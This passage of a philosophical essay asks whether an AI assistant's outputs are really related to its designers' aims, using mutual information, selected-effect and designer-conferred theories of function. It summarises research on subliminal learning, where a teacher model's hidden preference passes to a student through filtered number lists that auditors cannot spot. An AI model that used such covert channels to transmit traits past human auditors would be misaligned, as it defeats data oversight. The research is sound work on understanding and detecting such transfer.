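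By Dretske's strict standard, a single "no" doesn't carry the information that the company rewarded truth, because the probability that it did is only 0.9. Mutual information has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't depend on whether the outputs fit the objective. If the sign of the reward were reversed, so that 90 per cent of runs produced the answer the objective disfavours, the result would still be 0.53 bits. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches left for things on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. So covariation, like dependence, can hold whether outputs serve an objective or work against it.

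### A trait hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026) reports an unusually clear case of covariation that readers miss. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student" model, which starts from the same network as the teacher but never receives the instruction, on the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often outputs "cat". Other researchers have since repeated and extended the experiment, including Feng, Springer and colleagues in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026).

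Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both teacher and student. When students were trained on 25,800 number sequences, the size of the effect depended heavily on the training method. A student whose weights were all free to change named cats 3 per cent of the time. Other students learned only a low-rank adapter, a small correction that can change each block of weights in just a few directions. The student with the smallest adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time.

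The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary requests, after removing anything about letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student, trained on answers to the same requests from a model that hadn't been trained to count letters, scored 26.6 per cent. Since the two students differed only in which model had written their data, the teacher's skill must have affected its apparently unrelated answers.

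The teacher's number sequences therefore covary with its trait, but an auditor who compares a list of numbers with the phrase "loves cats" will find no match. The student doesn't seem to need to notice the relation either. Training raises the probability of certain numbers, and no step compares them with anything about animals. The lists from a cat-loving teacher would differ statistically from those of an owl-loving one even if nobody trained a student on them.

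The case also involves a common cause. The instruction makes the teacher both praise cats and write those numbers, and neither behavior causes the other.

The student's starting network matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues trained two models on the same million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings, while a student based on Llama, a different model, did so in only a few per cent. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not transfer to a different model, although that model could learn the task directly. Feng and colleagues' two students received the same information, since their data were the same, but they differed in how far they could extract it. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format.

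A simpler experiment suggests why the starting network matters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no task. Training one such network, the teacher, on digits changes its inner layers, which also shifts the extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise, and becomes better at recognising digits. The paper also analyses an idealised case in which each network takes a single small training step. In that case, if the starting weights are the same, copying the extra outputs moves the student in a direction that helps with the digits, or at least doesn't hurt.

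*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single direction in the network's internal activity. The instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's activity in this direction, and training on the numbers pushes the student's activity in a similar one. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference barely transferred. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is so weak.

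Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, gave the teacher its bias by adding such a direction to its activity. They then froze an untrained copy of the model and searched for the one direction that best accounted for the teacher's numbers. The direction they found closely resembled the original, and adding it to the model led the model to describe the bias in words. So a suitable procedure can recover the trait from the numbers, even though reading them doesn't reveal it.

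The effect depends on the conditions. With the original method, which uses an instruction, Morgulis and Hewitt found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a student named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time with the standard opening instructions it had seen in training, but only 12.9 per cent without them. They concluded that the effect is an artefact of low-rank adapters. Feng and colleagues' results count against that conclusion, because students without adapters also acquired the preference strongly when trained on 500,000 sequences.

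Traits do pass between different models in a related experiment that uses ordinary prose instead of numbers, but a careful reader might notice signs of them in the text. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one row in two hundred of the data from a teacher that favored Catholicism. The number experiments are therefore better evidence of covariation that comparing texts would miss.

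### A model trained only once

These experiments compare many models, whereas a company usually trains the assistant it deploys only once. The company's objective took only one value, so nothing can have varied with it. The assistant's millions of answers don't help, because the objective was the same for all of them. Its answers about capitals, for example, vary with the country and not with the company's wishes.

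An opponent can therefore argue that covariation belongs to a range of cases, and that if an observer has to choose the range, the observer seems to supply part of the relation. The choice has a large effect on the mutual information, which was 0.53 bits when the company tossed a coin to pick its objective. Suppose the company had instead been 99 per cent likely to choose truth. Training works exactly as before, and the answer still follows whichever objective is chosen 90 per cent of the time, but the mutual information falls to about 0.025 bits. If the company would never have considered another objective, it is zero. The outputs therefore carry less information about the designers' intentions when those intentions are firmer, which is an odd result for a measure of how the two are related.

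The defender can reply that a tree also grows only once, yet its rings carry information about its age because the way it grows would have produced fewer rings in fewer years. Training likewise has places where the objective enters, such as the instructions to raters and the scores, and the interventions used to test counterfactual dependence can change these inputs. The actual process determines what each setting would have led to, even if nobody tries it, so it also determines the range. The eleven constitutions that Maiya and colleagues used are a small sample of such a range.

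This reply deals well with the problem about odds. Engineers describe a communication channel by its capacity, which is the highest mutual information it could have under any assignment of odds to the inputs. For the lemon-juice question, which has two possible objectives, the capacity is 0.53 bits however likely the company was to choose either objective, so a strong preference for truth no longer makes the relation vanish.

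The reply is weaker on which objectives belong in the range, and changing the list can change the capacity. As with counterfactual dependence, choosing the alternatives doesn't create the pattern among them, but the number of bits does depend on that choice.

If possible interventions supply the range, though, covariation in a single model consists of counterfactual dependence and can't be separate evidence for a real relation. It still describes which outputs go with which objectives across many alternatives, which a single pair of runs can't show. Relying on interventions also excludes misleading cases like that of the rich companies, because changing a company's aim while holding its data fixed would show whether the aim made any difference.

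### Too many things covary with outputs

Interventions don't narrow down what outputs covary with. Someone could also change the chips, the data supplier or the raters' pay. Chips can differ slightly in how they round numbers, which may change the outcome of an erratic training run. Another supplier would provide different examples, and better-paid raters might read more carefully. An assistant's outputs plausibly covary with all of these, but they don't serve the chips, just as they don't serve the random seed.

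Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their loosest notion of representation has this problem. Under that notion, causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the related point that a state inside a network may covary with distant objects, nearer causes and background conditions all at once. They also cite a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size, so the problem may be worse for the most capable systems.

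We can't identify what an assistant serves by choosing whatever its outputs carry most information about. Suppose a company is equally likely to buy text from a British or an American supplier, and the assistant's spelling matches the supplier's in 95 per cent of runs. The spelling then carries about 0.71 bits of information about the supplier, which is more than the answer about lemon juice carries about the objective, but the assistant doesn't serve the supplier by writing "colour".

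Baker and colleagues list three conditions that people add to bare information: it is useful for the system's goals, it is in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. Usefulness presupposes goals, and part of the dispute is which goals an assistant's outputs serve. The condition of actual use is too easily met, because each training step's calculations use the supplier's text as well as the scores.

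A more promising addition is to require that outputs match objectives in content. Lewis described a pattern of control like this, in which different objectives would mostly have led to the outputs they specified. This requirement excludes chips, suppliers and pay, because a chip or an hourly wage doesn't specify what the outputs should be. Unlike mutual information, it also excludes the reversed sign.

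Subliminal learning shows that even this isn't enough. Suppose a company wants a model that continues number sequences and buys training data generated by another firm's model, without knowing that the firm had told that model to love cats. After training, the company's model favours cats. If the instruction had been about owls, the company's model would probably have favoured owls. Its answers about animals covary with the other firm's instruction and match it in content, but the instruction was meant for a different model, and the company never wanted a preference for either animal.

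The company's training never scored an answer about animals, so the preference was a side effect of getting the numbers right. To single out the company's own objective, we seem to need to explain why training kept a behaviour, as well as what the behaviour varies with. Selection is the obvious candidate for that explanation.

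## Does training give a network functions by selection?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects vary with how fast it beats, but biologists say that only pumping is its function. Many philosophers explain the difference by the heart's evolutionary history. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why their descendants have hearts, whereas the noise was a by-product of the pumping.

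The model that came to favour cats through training on number sequences may be a similar case. If training is a kind of selection, continuing the sequences is a function of the model, and favouring cats is a by-product, like the noise a heart makes.

### What the heart is for

Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that a thing has the function of doing Z when it is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump. But this definition covers too much. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak meets Wright's definition, but poisoning people isn't its function.

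Later definitions exclude the leak by requiring a particular kind of history. For Ruth Millikan (1984), a thing has a function if it belongs to a family whose members are copied from one another and what the earlier members did helps explain why the later ones exist. Karen Neander (1991) tied the functions of an organism's parts specifically to natural selection. On both accounts, a trait's selected-effect function is a past effect that explains why the trait persisted or spread.

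Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) gives three reasons to accept a theory of this kind. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose holding up glasses. It lets a function explain why a trait exists without making causes run backwards in time. If some biologists are right that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, the explanation is that stripes deterred flies from biting earlier zebras. The theory also allows a thing to have a function that it can't perform, as a broken arm does.

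Dependence and covariation can hold for false answers as well as true ones, so they can't account for this last kind of failure. But if the assistant has the function of giving true answers, a false answer about a drug dose fails to meet a standard. Past events set that standard, so the answer fails even if no one compares it with an aim.

Selected functions also explain the case of the assistant that learned that bats can see well. In the two-run test, the correction doesn't depend on the reward for truth, because a reward for pleasing answers would have corrected the assistant too. But a selected function depends only on what happened in the actual run. If the network kept the corrected answer because raters scored it highly for being true, it doesn't matter what another reward would have done.

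According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of selected functions usually allow them to arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process". Whether training gives a network such functions therefore depends largely on whether it is similar to natural selection in the right way.

### One network and no offspring

Natural selection acts on a population whose members vary and reproduce. Training usually involves a single network, which does not reproduce or compete with others. Training adjusts that network's weights instead of selecting among different sets of weights.

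Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and selection*, raised a related doubt about David Papineau's suggestion that beliefs get functions from the learning that produced them. She started from David Hull and colleagues' account of selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment, where the interaction affects what gets copied. She concluded that some kinds of human learning fit a slightly modified version of this account but many don't. If she is right, showing that a network learned something doesn't show that selection gave it a function.

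Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a different contrast, that mutations are random while each training update moves the weights towards lower loss. They think this difference is irrelevant because both evolution and training optimise something, and so give a clear sense of a goal and of what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

This seems too quick. In the earlier example of a network with one weight θ and loss (θ − 3)², an update moves the weight from 5 to 4.6. A clear case of selection would be to make two copies of the network, set the weight to 4.6 in one and 5.4 in the other, measure losses of 2.56 and 5.76, and delete the worse copy. The surviving weight would be there because of the loss it had produced. Gradient descent reaches 4.6 without running the network at either value. It calculates the slope of the loss at 5, so the new weight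 is there because a slightly smaller weight *would* have lowered the loss, not because of the effects of any earlier weight of 4.6.

It is also hard to find anything this update retains. It replaces 5 with 4.6, and the next update replaces 4.6 with 4.28. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so no value lasts until the weight is very close to 3. The weight then stays there because the slope is zero. But a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl for much the same reason, and staying there isn't the marble's function.

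Companies sometimes train several versions of a model and release the one that does best on their tests. This is selection on almost any account. But it acts on whole networks, and it explains why one assistant is in use rather than another, not why either gives the answers it does.

### Retention without copying

Garson sees no good reason to require copying. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential *retention* within a population. He argues that our reasons for thinking natural selection creates functions, such as its power to explain why a trait exists, apply equally to some processes in which nothing reproduces. He doesn't argue that these processes closely resemble natural selection.

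Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, over the next few months most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If they cover both eyes, the cells remain able to respond to either. Lack of use alone therefore can't explain why cells stop responding to a single covered eye, and the active connections seem to drive out the inactive ones. For Garson, a surviving connection has the function of carrying visual information because doing so caused it to survive. Connections don't have offspring, so the traditional theory gives them no function of this direct kind.

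Garson doesn't think every lasting change creates a function. Under Hebb's rule, two cells become more likely to fire together after one has often activated the other. He says this process can at most amplify existing functions unless connections also compete. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function either, because the survival of one rock usually makes no difference to the others.

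Rocks in a pile do wear each other down, so he adds a measure: the fraction of possible pairs in a group that affect each other's survival. The higher this fraction, the more the group resembles a population. In his pile of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, which gives 0.4. For nerve endings competing to control one muscle fibre in a newborn rat, the figure is close to 1, since only one ending can remain.

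Garson offers this as a theory of biological functions and says it needn't cover artefacts. Applying it to networks therefore goes beyond his claims, but his criteria are useful for examining a training update.

### What an update keeps

A lone weight sliding towards 3 has no competitors, so by these criteria it acquires no function. Answers in reward training do compete. Suppose that a network asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "Sydney" with 0.5 and "Melbourne" with 0.1. It produces these probabilities by giving each answer an internal score and converting the scores into numbers that add up to 1. Raters then give "Canberra" a reward of 1 and the others 0. If training could adjust the internal scores directly, the average change in the score zᵢ of answer i under the simplest form of reward training would be

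Δzᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the answer's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward, here 0.4. With a learning rate η of 1, the score of "Canberra" rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24. The score of "Sydney" falls by 0.2 and that of "Melbourne" by 0.04. After the update, "Canberra" has a probability of about 0.5 and "Sydney" about 0.4, while "Melbourne" has slipped slightly below 0.1.

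Biologists use an expression of the same form, p(f − f̄), for how quickly a type's share of a population changes, where f is the type's fitness and f̄ is the population's average. Their expression gives the change in the share itself, not in an underlying score, but the competition is similar. An answer can become more probable only if others become less probable. The answers in every pair affect each other's chances, so Garson's measure is 1.

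The update strengthens the tendency to say "Canberra" at the expense of the tendency to say "Sydney" because the network sometimes said "Canberra" and raters rewarded it. The lone weight had no such past effects. Garson describes trial-and-error learning in nearly the same way, as arguably the retention of one behavioural disposition over another. There is therefore a good case that reward training creates functions, at least if retention without copying is enough.

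Reward training may contribute little to a particular answer. If the network already said "Canberra" with probability 0.97 when reward training began, the same formula gives a change of only about 0.03. Earlier training on text had already made the answer very likely, and the raters' scores may have done little more than stop later updates from making it less likely. The answer could then have two functions, to continue text as people usually write it and to score well with raters.

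Learning from labelled examples is less like trial and error. The developers supply the answer "Canberra", and the update makes it more probable even if the network has never given it. This is closer to imitation, which Garson says need not involve anything like selection.

Training on labels may still select connections inside the network, even when it doesn't select answers. Suppose two internal patterns both raise the probability of the right label. Once one of them brings that probability close to 1, little error remains, and updates hardly strengthen the other. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At an exaggerated rate of 1 per cent a step, a weight that no update restores falls to less than 1 per cent of its size after 500 steps, while a useful weight settles where the updates balance the decay. The useful connection then persists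 because of what it did, much as the synapse from the kitten's open eye does.

### What training might have selected for

Philosophers who apply selected functions to AI systems mostly agree that training selects for some effect, but they disagree about which one. The system's outputs would be related to whichever effect training selects for.

Butlin argues that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, certain internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas. Training tended to preserve the weights through which these patterns produced the label "panda". The selected effect is the correct label for each individual picture.

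He contrasts AlexNet with a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. Its training kept actions for their contribution to the total reward over a whole stretch of play. Suppose that fetching a key scores nothing but opens a door to treasure. After each action, the system adjusts its estimate of that action's value in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is that of the best action now available. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose fetching the key earns no immediate reward and has an estimated value of 2, the best next action has an estimated value of 10, and γ is 0.9. The result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate for fetching the key rises. Actions can therefore persist because of what they make possible later.

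Butlin concludes that both systems have parts with functions, but that only the game-player has goals. He denies goals to language models trained only to predict text, because their outputs never affect their later inputs during that training. But a reward-trained assistant plausibly passes his test for having goals, because raters score its whole answer and each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Its goal would then be a high score, and his account doesn't show that this amounts to a goal of telling the truth.

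Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. This is so general that it gives every part of a network the same function, as if we said that the heart, the liver and the eye were all for leaving offspring. They reach a more specific function by arguing that a network may need to track the world to predict text. For example, predicting the next word in a physics textbook is easier with some internal model of physics.

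Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A separate program could read the contents of each square from the model's internal states with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered those states, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. These results are good evidence that the model has states that track the board, and uses them. It is also plausible that training kept these states *because* they tracked the board, since the states help with prediction. But that is a claim about the model's history, and a finished model's behaviour can't establish it.

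Coelho Mollo and Millière make that further claim in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first posted in 2023 and published in final form in 2026. They ask how the internal states of a model trained on text could be about dogs or rainstorms and not just about words. They answer that a state has to carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of human writers, and that the system has to have kept the state because it carried that information. They are most confident about fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model helpful or accurate. If developers reward accurate answers, the model's success depends on how the world is, so states that help it succeed persist because of what they indicate about the world. They are more tentative about text prediction alone, which they think may be enough in formal domains such as board games.

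*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes this. It argues that text prediction gives a model representations of which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. The disagreement matters even if everyone accepts that training selects. When a rater rewards the answer "Canberra" as Australia's capital, the answer is true and the rater also believes it. Training might have kept the answer for either reason, and the two reasons favour different answers only when raters are mistaken.

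In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a more modest conclusion about a simpler system. Word2Vec, an early language-processing method, gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Mallory treats embeddings as what Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe a situation and direct a response at once. A bee's dance, for example, shows where nectar is and sends other bees there. On Mallory's account, an embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears, so the embedding of "Canberra" would be about how the word is used, not about the city. This doesn't contradict Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of fine-tuned assistants, because nobody rewarded Word2Vec for accuracy.

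Training may also have selected something that no human word describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models with such unusual histories could track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match our concepts. If they are right, an output could have a definite function that its designers would not recognise as anything they asked for.

### A network made by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to turn a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" would walk and talk like Davidson but have no evolutionary or personal history. Landau and Keren treat Swampman as a challenge to theories on which a state represents something because of how it came about.

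A network could have a similar origin. A trained model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each is stored as a string of 112 billion ones and zeros. A random generator could in principle produce the same string, although the probability is 1 in 2 to the power of 112 billion. The resulting network would answer every question as the trained one does. But none of its weights persisted because of anything they did, so on a selected-effect theory it has no functions. If both networks give the same false answer about a drug dose, only the trained one can be failing to perform its function.

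Butlin accepts the corresponding verdict about people, and thinks a replica of this kind would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who agreed that a program printing random city names has no special relation to the designers' wish for truth should find the verdict about the chance network easier to accept. The network is a vastly larger version of that program, and although it gives more right answers, they are still right by luck.

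Suppose a company later tests the chance network, finds its answers useful and keeps it running instead of a rival network. Its answers now help to explain why it is still running. On Garson's view, the network could acquire a function through this retention, even though its weights haven't changed.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay, avoids the verdict by dropping the requirement of an actual history. It holds that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can understand them well as optimised to match the world, much as we can explain a grandmaster's moves by a desire to win. That might be a good theory of meaning, but it doesn't help show that training creates a relation to designers, because the chance network would have the same status as the trained one even though no designer had any part in making it. And if being optimised amounts to being well understood in a certain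 way, whether a network is optimised may again depend on an observer.

This verdict is uncomfortable because it implies that only one of two identically behaving networks has functions, so functions seem to make no difference to behaviour. Once the weights are fixed, the history that produced them has no further effect on what the network does. A critic could conclude that calling "Canberra" the product of a selected function adds nothing to an explanation of why the assistant said it.

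Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring, but an electrician's work explains why pressing that button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. Likewise, the user's question triggers "Canberra", and the history of scores helps to explain why the network turns that question into that answer, whereas only luck explains why the chance network does.

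This answers the charge that functions explain nothing, but the critic is still partly right. Someone who could read the weights perfectly could predict what the assistant will say without knowing its training history. That doesn't seem to threaten a claim about relations, though. A scar is related to the burn that caused it, even though the present state of the skin is enough to predict how it will look tomorrow.

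### Copies and students

Companies run an assistant on many machines by copying its weights. The copy on a particular machine has not itself been through training, but unlike the chance network, it has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of what they did in training. The copy therefore inherits the original's functions, just as a newborn's heart has the function of pumping before it has contributed to anyone's survival. Copies also satisfy Millikan's requirement of copying, which the original network does not.

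A damaged copy of a trained network also inherits the network's functions. If a transmission error corrupts some of the weights and the assistant starts to invent drug doses, the copy has a function it can no longer perform. A network that had the same weights by chance would give the same wrong doses without malfunctioning.

Distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, is harder to classify. Butlin imagines a similar case, in which developers use labelled examples to train a system that mimics a reinforcement learner perfectly. The learner's actions persisted because they led to reward, but the mimic's training was sensitive only to whether its outputs matched the examples. Reward explains the mimic's behaviour only because it shaped those examples. Butlin concludes that the mimic isn't an agent, even though it behaves exactly like one.

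On this reasoning, a student trained to copy a truthful assistant has the function of matching its teacher, not of telling the truth. If the teacher mistakenly says that bats are blind and the student learns to say so too, the teacher has failed at what its training selected for, but the student has done what its own training selected for.

However, if the company chose this teacher because its answers were true, their truth helps to explain why the student gives them. Millikan treats a learned behaviour as a copy of earlier instances of that behaviour. Her view could be extended to student networks, so that the answer "Canberra" is copied from one network to another and keeps its function. It may be best to say that the student's answers have both functions, one from its own training and one from its ancestry, provided that the ancestry explains why the company used them.

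This affects some of the evidence about how outputs depend on written objectives. In the first stage of Maiya and colleagues' training on constitutions, the updates favoured answers that resembled a larger model's. The constitution helped determine the larger model's answers, but no update was based on whether an answer complied with it.

### Whatever was selected for

According to the argument for a real relation, a relation that rests on causal dependence is real. Selected functions support this claim by supplying such a relation, one much narrower than causal dependence in general. An assistant's outputs depend on chips, random seeds and suppliers, but those causes don't explain, in terms of what the answers did, why training kept some answers over others. The relation also sets a standard, so an output can fail to perform its function and still be related to it.

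The raters' comparisons don't make this relation a relation of reason. Breeders also compared dogs when they bred greyhounds from the fastest ones, and greyhounds would still be fast because of that breeding even if everyone forgot it.

However, the support is strongest for answers that a network tried and raters rewarded, weaker for answers that developers supplied as labels, and absent for a single weight adjusted by gradient descent. It also relies on something like Garson's view that selection can work through retention instead of copying. Someone who thinks selection requires a reproducing population can deny that training gives the original network any selected functions. That person could still accept that the outputs have a real relation to the objective, but only as effect to cause, which sets no standard for the outputs to meet.

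Even on the generous view, selection relates outputs to whatever training selected for, which may not be what the designers wanted. In the OpenAI run with the reversed sign, the model learned to produce explicit text because earlier text of that kind had scored well on the reversed reward. Judged by what its training selected for, the model was working properly throughout the run. To say that it went wrong, we need another standard, and the obvious candidate is what the researchers meant it to do.

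## Functions that come from designers' intentions

A thing has a designer-conferred function because its makers or users intend it for some purpose. A can opener's function is to open cans because somebody made it for that, and it keeps this function when its blade is too blunt to cut. The first can opener also had this function, although no earlier can openers had survived because they opened cans. If AI systems have such functions, the model that OpenAI trained with a reversed reward sign had the function of writing positive continuations, regardless of what its reward selected for, and it failed to perform that function.

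### How a maker's purpose reaches the product

The first artifact of a new kind is a problem for theories that base functions on selection alone, because it has no history of selection. Artiga gives the example of the zip in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*. Gideon Sundback built his first one to join two edges of cloth, and it seems to have had that function at once, even if it didn't work yet.

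*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) allows for functions that come from designers' intentions. Millikan calls the functions things have through their history "proper functions". Many things have them because they are copies of earlier things that did something useful, but a thing can also derive one from whatever produced it.

Her example of a honeybee that has found nectar shows how this works, and Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out the steps. Natural selection gave bees a mechanism whose function is to produce a dance that matches the location of the nectar, and so to send other bees there. If the nectar is to the southeast, the mechanism has the more specific function, for the moment, of sending them southeast. The dance it produces then has the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has ever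 danced in exactly that way. In general, a product has F₂ as a derived proper function when

1. its producer has both F₁ and F₂ as functions,
2. the producer performs F₂ by first performing F₁, and
3. it made the product in roughly the way that normally explains how it performs F₁.

For the bee, F₁ is making the dance and F₂ is sending other bees to the nectar.

Millikan thinks that intentions have proper functions too, and that an intention's function is to bring about what is intended. An intention to open cans has the function of getting cans open. So the designers' intention that users get true answers has the function of getting them true answers, which it does by first producing a suitable assistant. The assistant therefore has the derived function of giving true answers.

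The third condition excludes the dinner guest's spilled wine. His wish to impress his host caused the spill, but not in the way intentions normally bring about their goals, so the spill doesn't have the function of impressing anyone. Derived functions thus connect a product to *what* somebody wanted, which causal dependence alone could not do.

It is less clear how far production can go wrong before the product has no derived function. Millikan expects some products to be unable to do their job, because producers sometimes work in abnormal conditions. Roloff doesn't define how much abnormality is permitted. In the OpenAI run, the researchers chose the starting network, the passages and the labelling instructions to serve their purpose, but one change to the code defeated it. Their model seems more like a can opener with its blade mounted backwards, which still has a derived function, than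 like spilled wine, which has none.

On this account, designers' purposes ultimately depend on evolution, which produced the mechanisms that form intentions. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) disputes this dependence, arguing that even if intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them both have proper functions, that doesn't show that intentions are purposeful only because of biology. The link between designers and assistant holds whether or not this objection is right, because the link requires only that the designers had a purpose and that the purpose helped to produce the assistant.

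### Searle on functions and observers

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, John Searle (1995) holds that all functions depend on minds. A screwdriver has its mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but he says it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. He calls such features observer-relative. They can still be matters of fact, so someone who takes the screwdriver for a chisel is mistaken.

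He holds that even the functions of hearts are observer-relative. Hearts pump blood, and pumping keeps animals alive, whether or not anyone knows it. When we call pumping the heart's *function*, we add the judgment that survival is worth having. If we cared most about glorifying God with thumping noises, he says, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

Searle makes three objections to historical theories such as Millikan's. First, he argues, the heart would still have the function of pumping even if the Darwinian account of its origin were false. Second, colds exist because they spread germs, but spreading germs isn't the function of a cold. Third, a history of causes and effects can't explain why we call one heart better than another.

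The first complaint misses Millikan's aim, which is to discover what functions are, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. People recognised water before they knew any chemistry, and imagined cases don't refute a definition of this sort. The second complaint is also doubtful, because a biologist might well say that sneezing has a function for the virus. The third is more serious, since functions were attractive largely because they set a standard that an output can fail to meet.

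For artefacts, the maker's intention can supply the standard of success. If designers intend to build a system that gives true answers, it fulfils their intention only if its answers are true. Searle accepts that people's mental states are intrinsic features of the world, although the functions they assign are not. So when the system gives a false answer about a drug dose, it fails by a standard that was in the designers' minds before anyone judged the answer.

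### Makers, users and critics

Even if functions are relative to observers, a function that designers confer need not be merely a relation of reason. By "observers and users" Searle means makers, designers, owners, buyers and sellers as well as people who merely look on, and these people stand in very different relations to the thing. The designers' intention helped to produce the assistant, whereas a critic who reads its answers years later and decides they are best understood as satire has no effect on the weights or the answers. Users fall between designers and critics. A person who puts a stone on a pile of papers doesn't alter the stone, but the person's purpose explains why it is there, and a user's instructions to an assistant can affect what it says next.

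Searle imagines that God would see no screwdrivers in the world, only people treating certain objects as screwdrivers. But God would also see somebody shaping steel so that it can turn screws. The relation between that person's intention and the steel involves a mind, but no mind has to create the relation by comparing things. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* similarly argues that designers intentionally give an artefact its shape and size, and intend the process by which it will later work, so the claim that its being an artefact is observer-relative seems "either false or trivial".

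Searle has another argument, based on how we describe a function. Oars are for rowing, and rowing is pushing against water with a lever that turns on a fixed point. Yet he denies that oars are for pushing against water in this way. He takes this as a clue that functions, unlike causes, involve a mind. He may be right, but the mind could be that of the boatbuilder, who made the oars for rowing and may never have thought about levers.

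A defender of the real relation could even accept Searle's use of the word "function". For an answer to serve what the designers wanted, that want must have helped to produce the answer, and the answer must match it. Searle thinks that tools generally need continued use to keep their functions. If everyone died tonight and the servers kept running, nobody would be left to use the assistant, but it would still be true that people who wanted true answers had built it to give them.

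### A coin sensor in Panama

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a coin sensor in a drinks machine, which he called a "two-bitser" after the slang for a quarter. A US quarter puts the sensor into a certain state, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state, because it reacts only to weight, thickness, diameter and material. We call it a mistake when the machine accepts a disc, but nothing inside the sensor distinguishes this from accepting a quarter. The sensor is a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters or discs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

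Someone then installs the sensor in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard machines can't tell the coins apart. The sensor goes into the same state as before, for the same physical reasons, but now accepting a quarter-balboa counts as correct and accepting a US quarter counts as a mistake.

Dennett thinks that if the holder of the local Pepsi franchise picked the sensor because it could detect quarter-balboas, it detects the first one correctly, even if a counter inside still shows ten years of American coins. If the sensor reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although the owners may soon notice that it is useful and adopt it.

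A user can give a thing a new function by selecting it for a purpose, even without changing it, so the maker's intention doesn't fix its function permanently. Something similar could happen to an assistant. Suppose a quiz company finds that an old, unreliable assistant makes plausible errors, and starts using it to supply wrong options for multiple-choice tests. When the assistant names Sydney as Australia's capital, its answer serves the company's purpose but still fails by the standard of the people who trained it.

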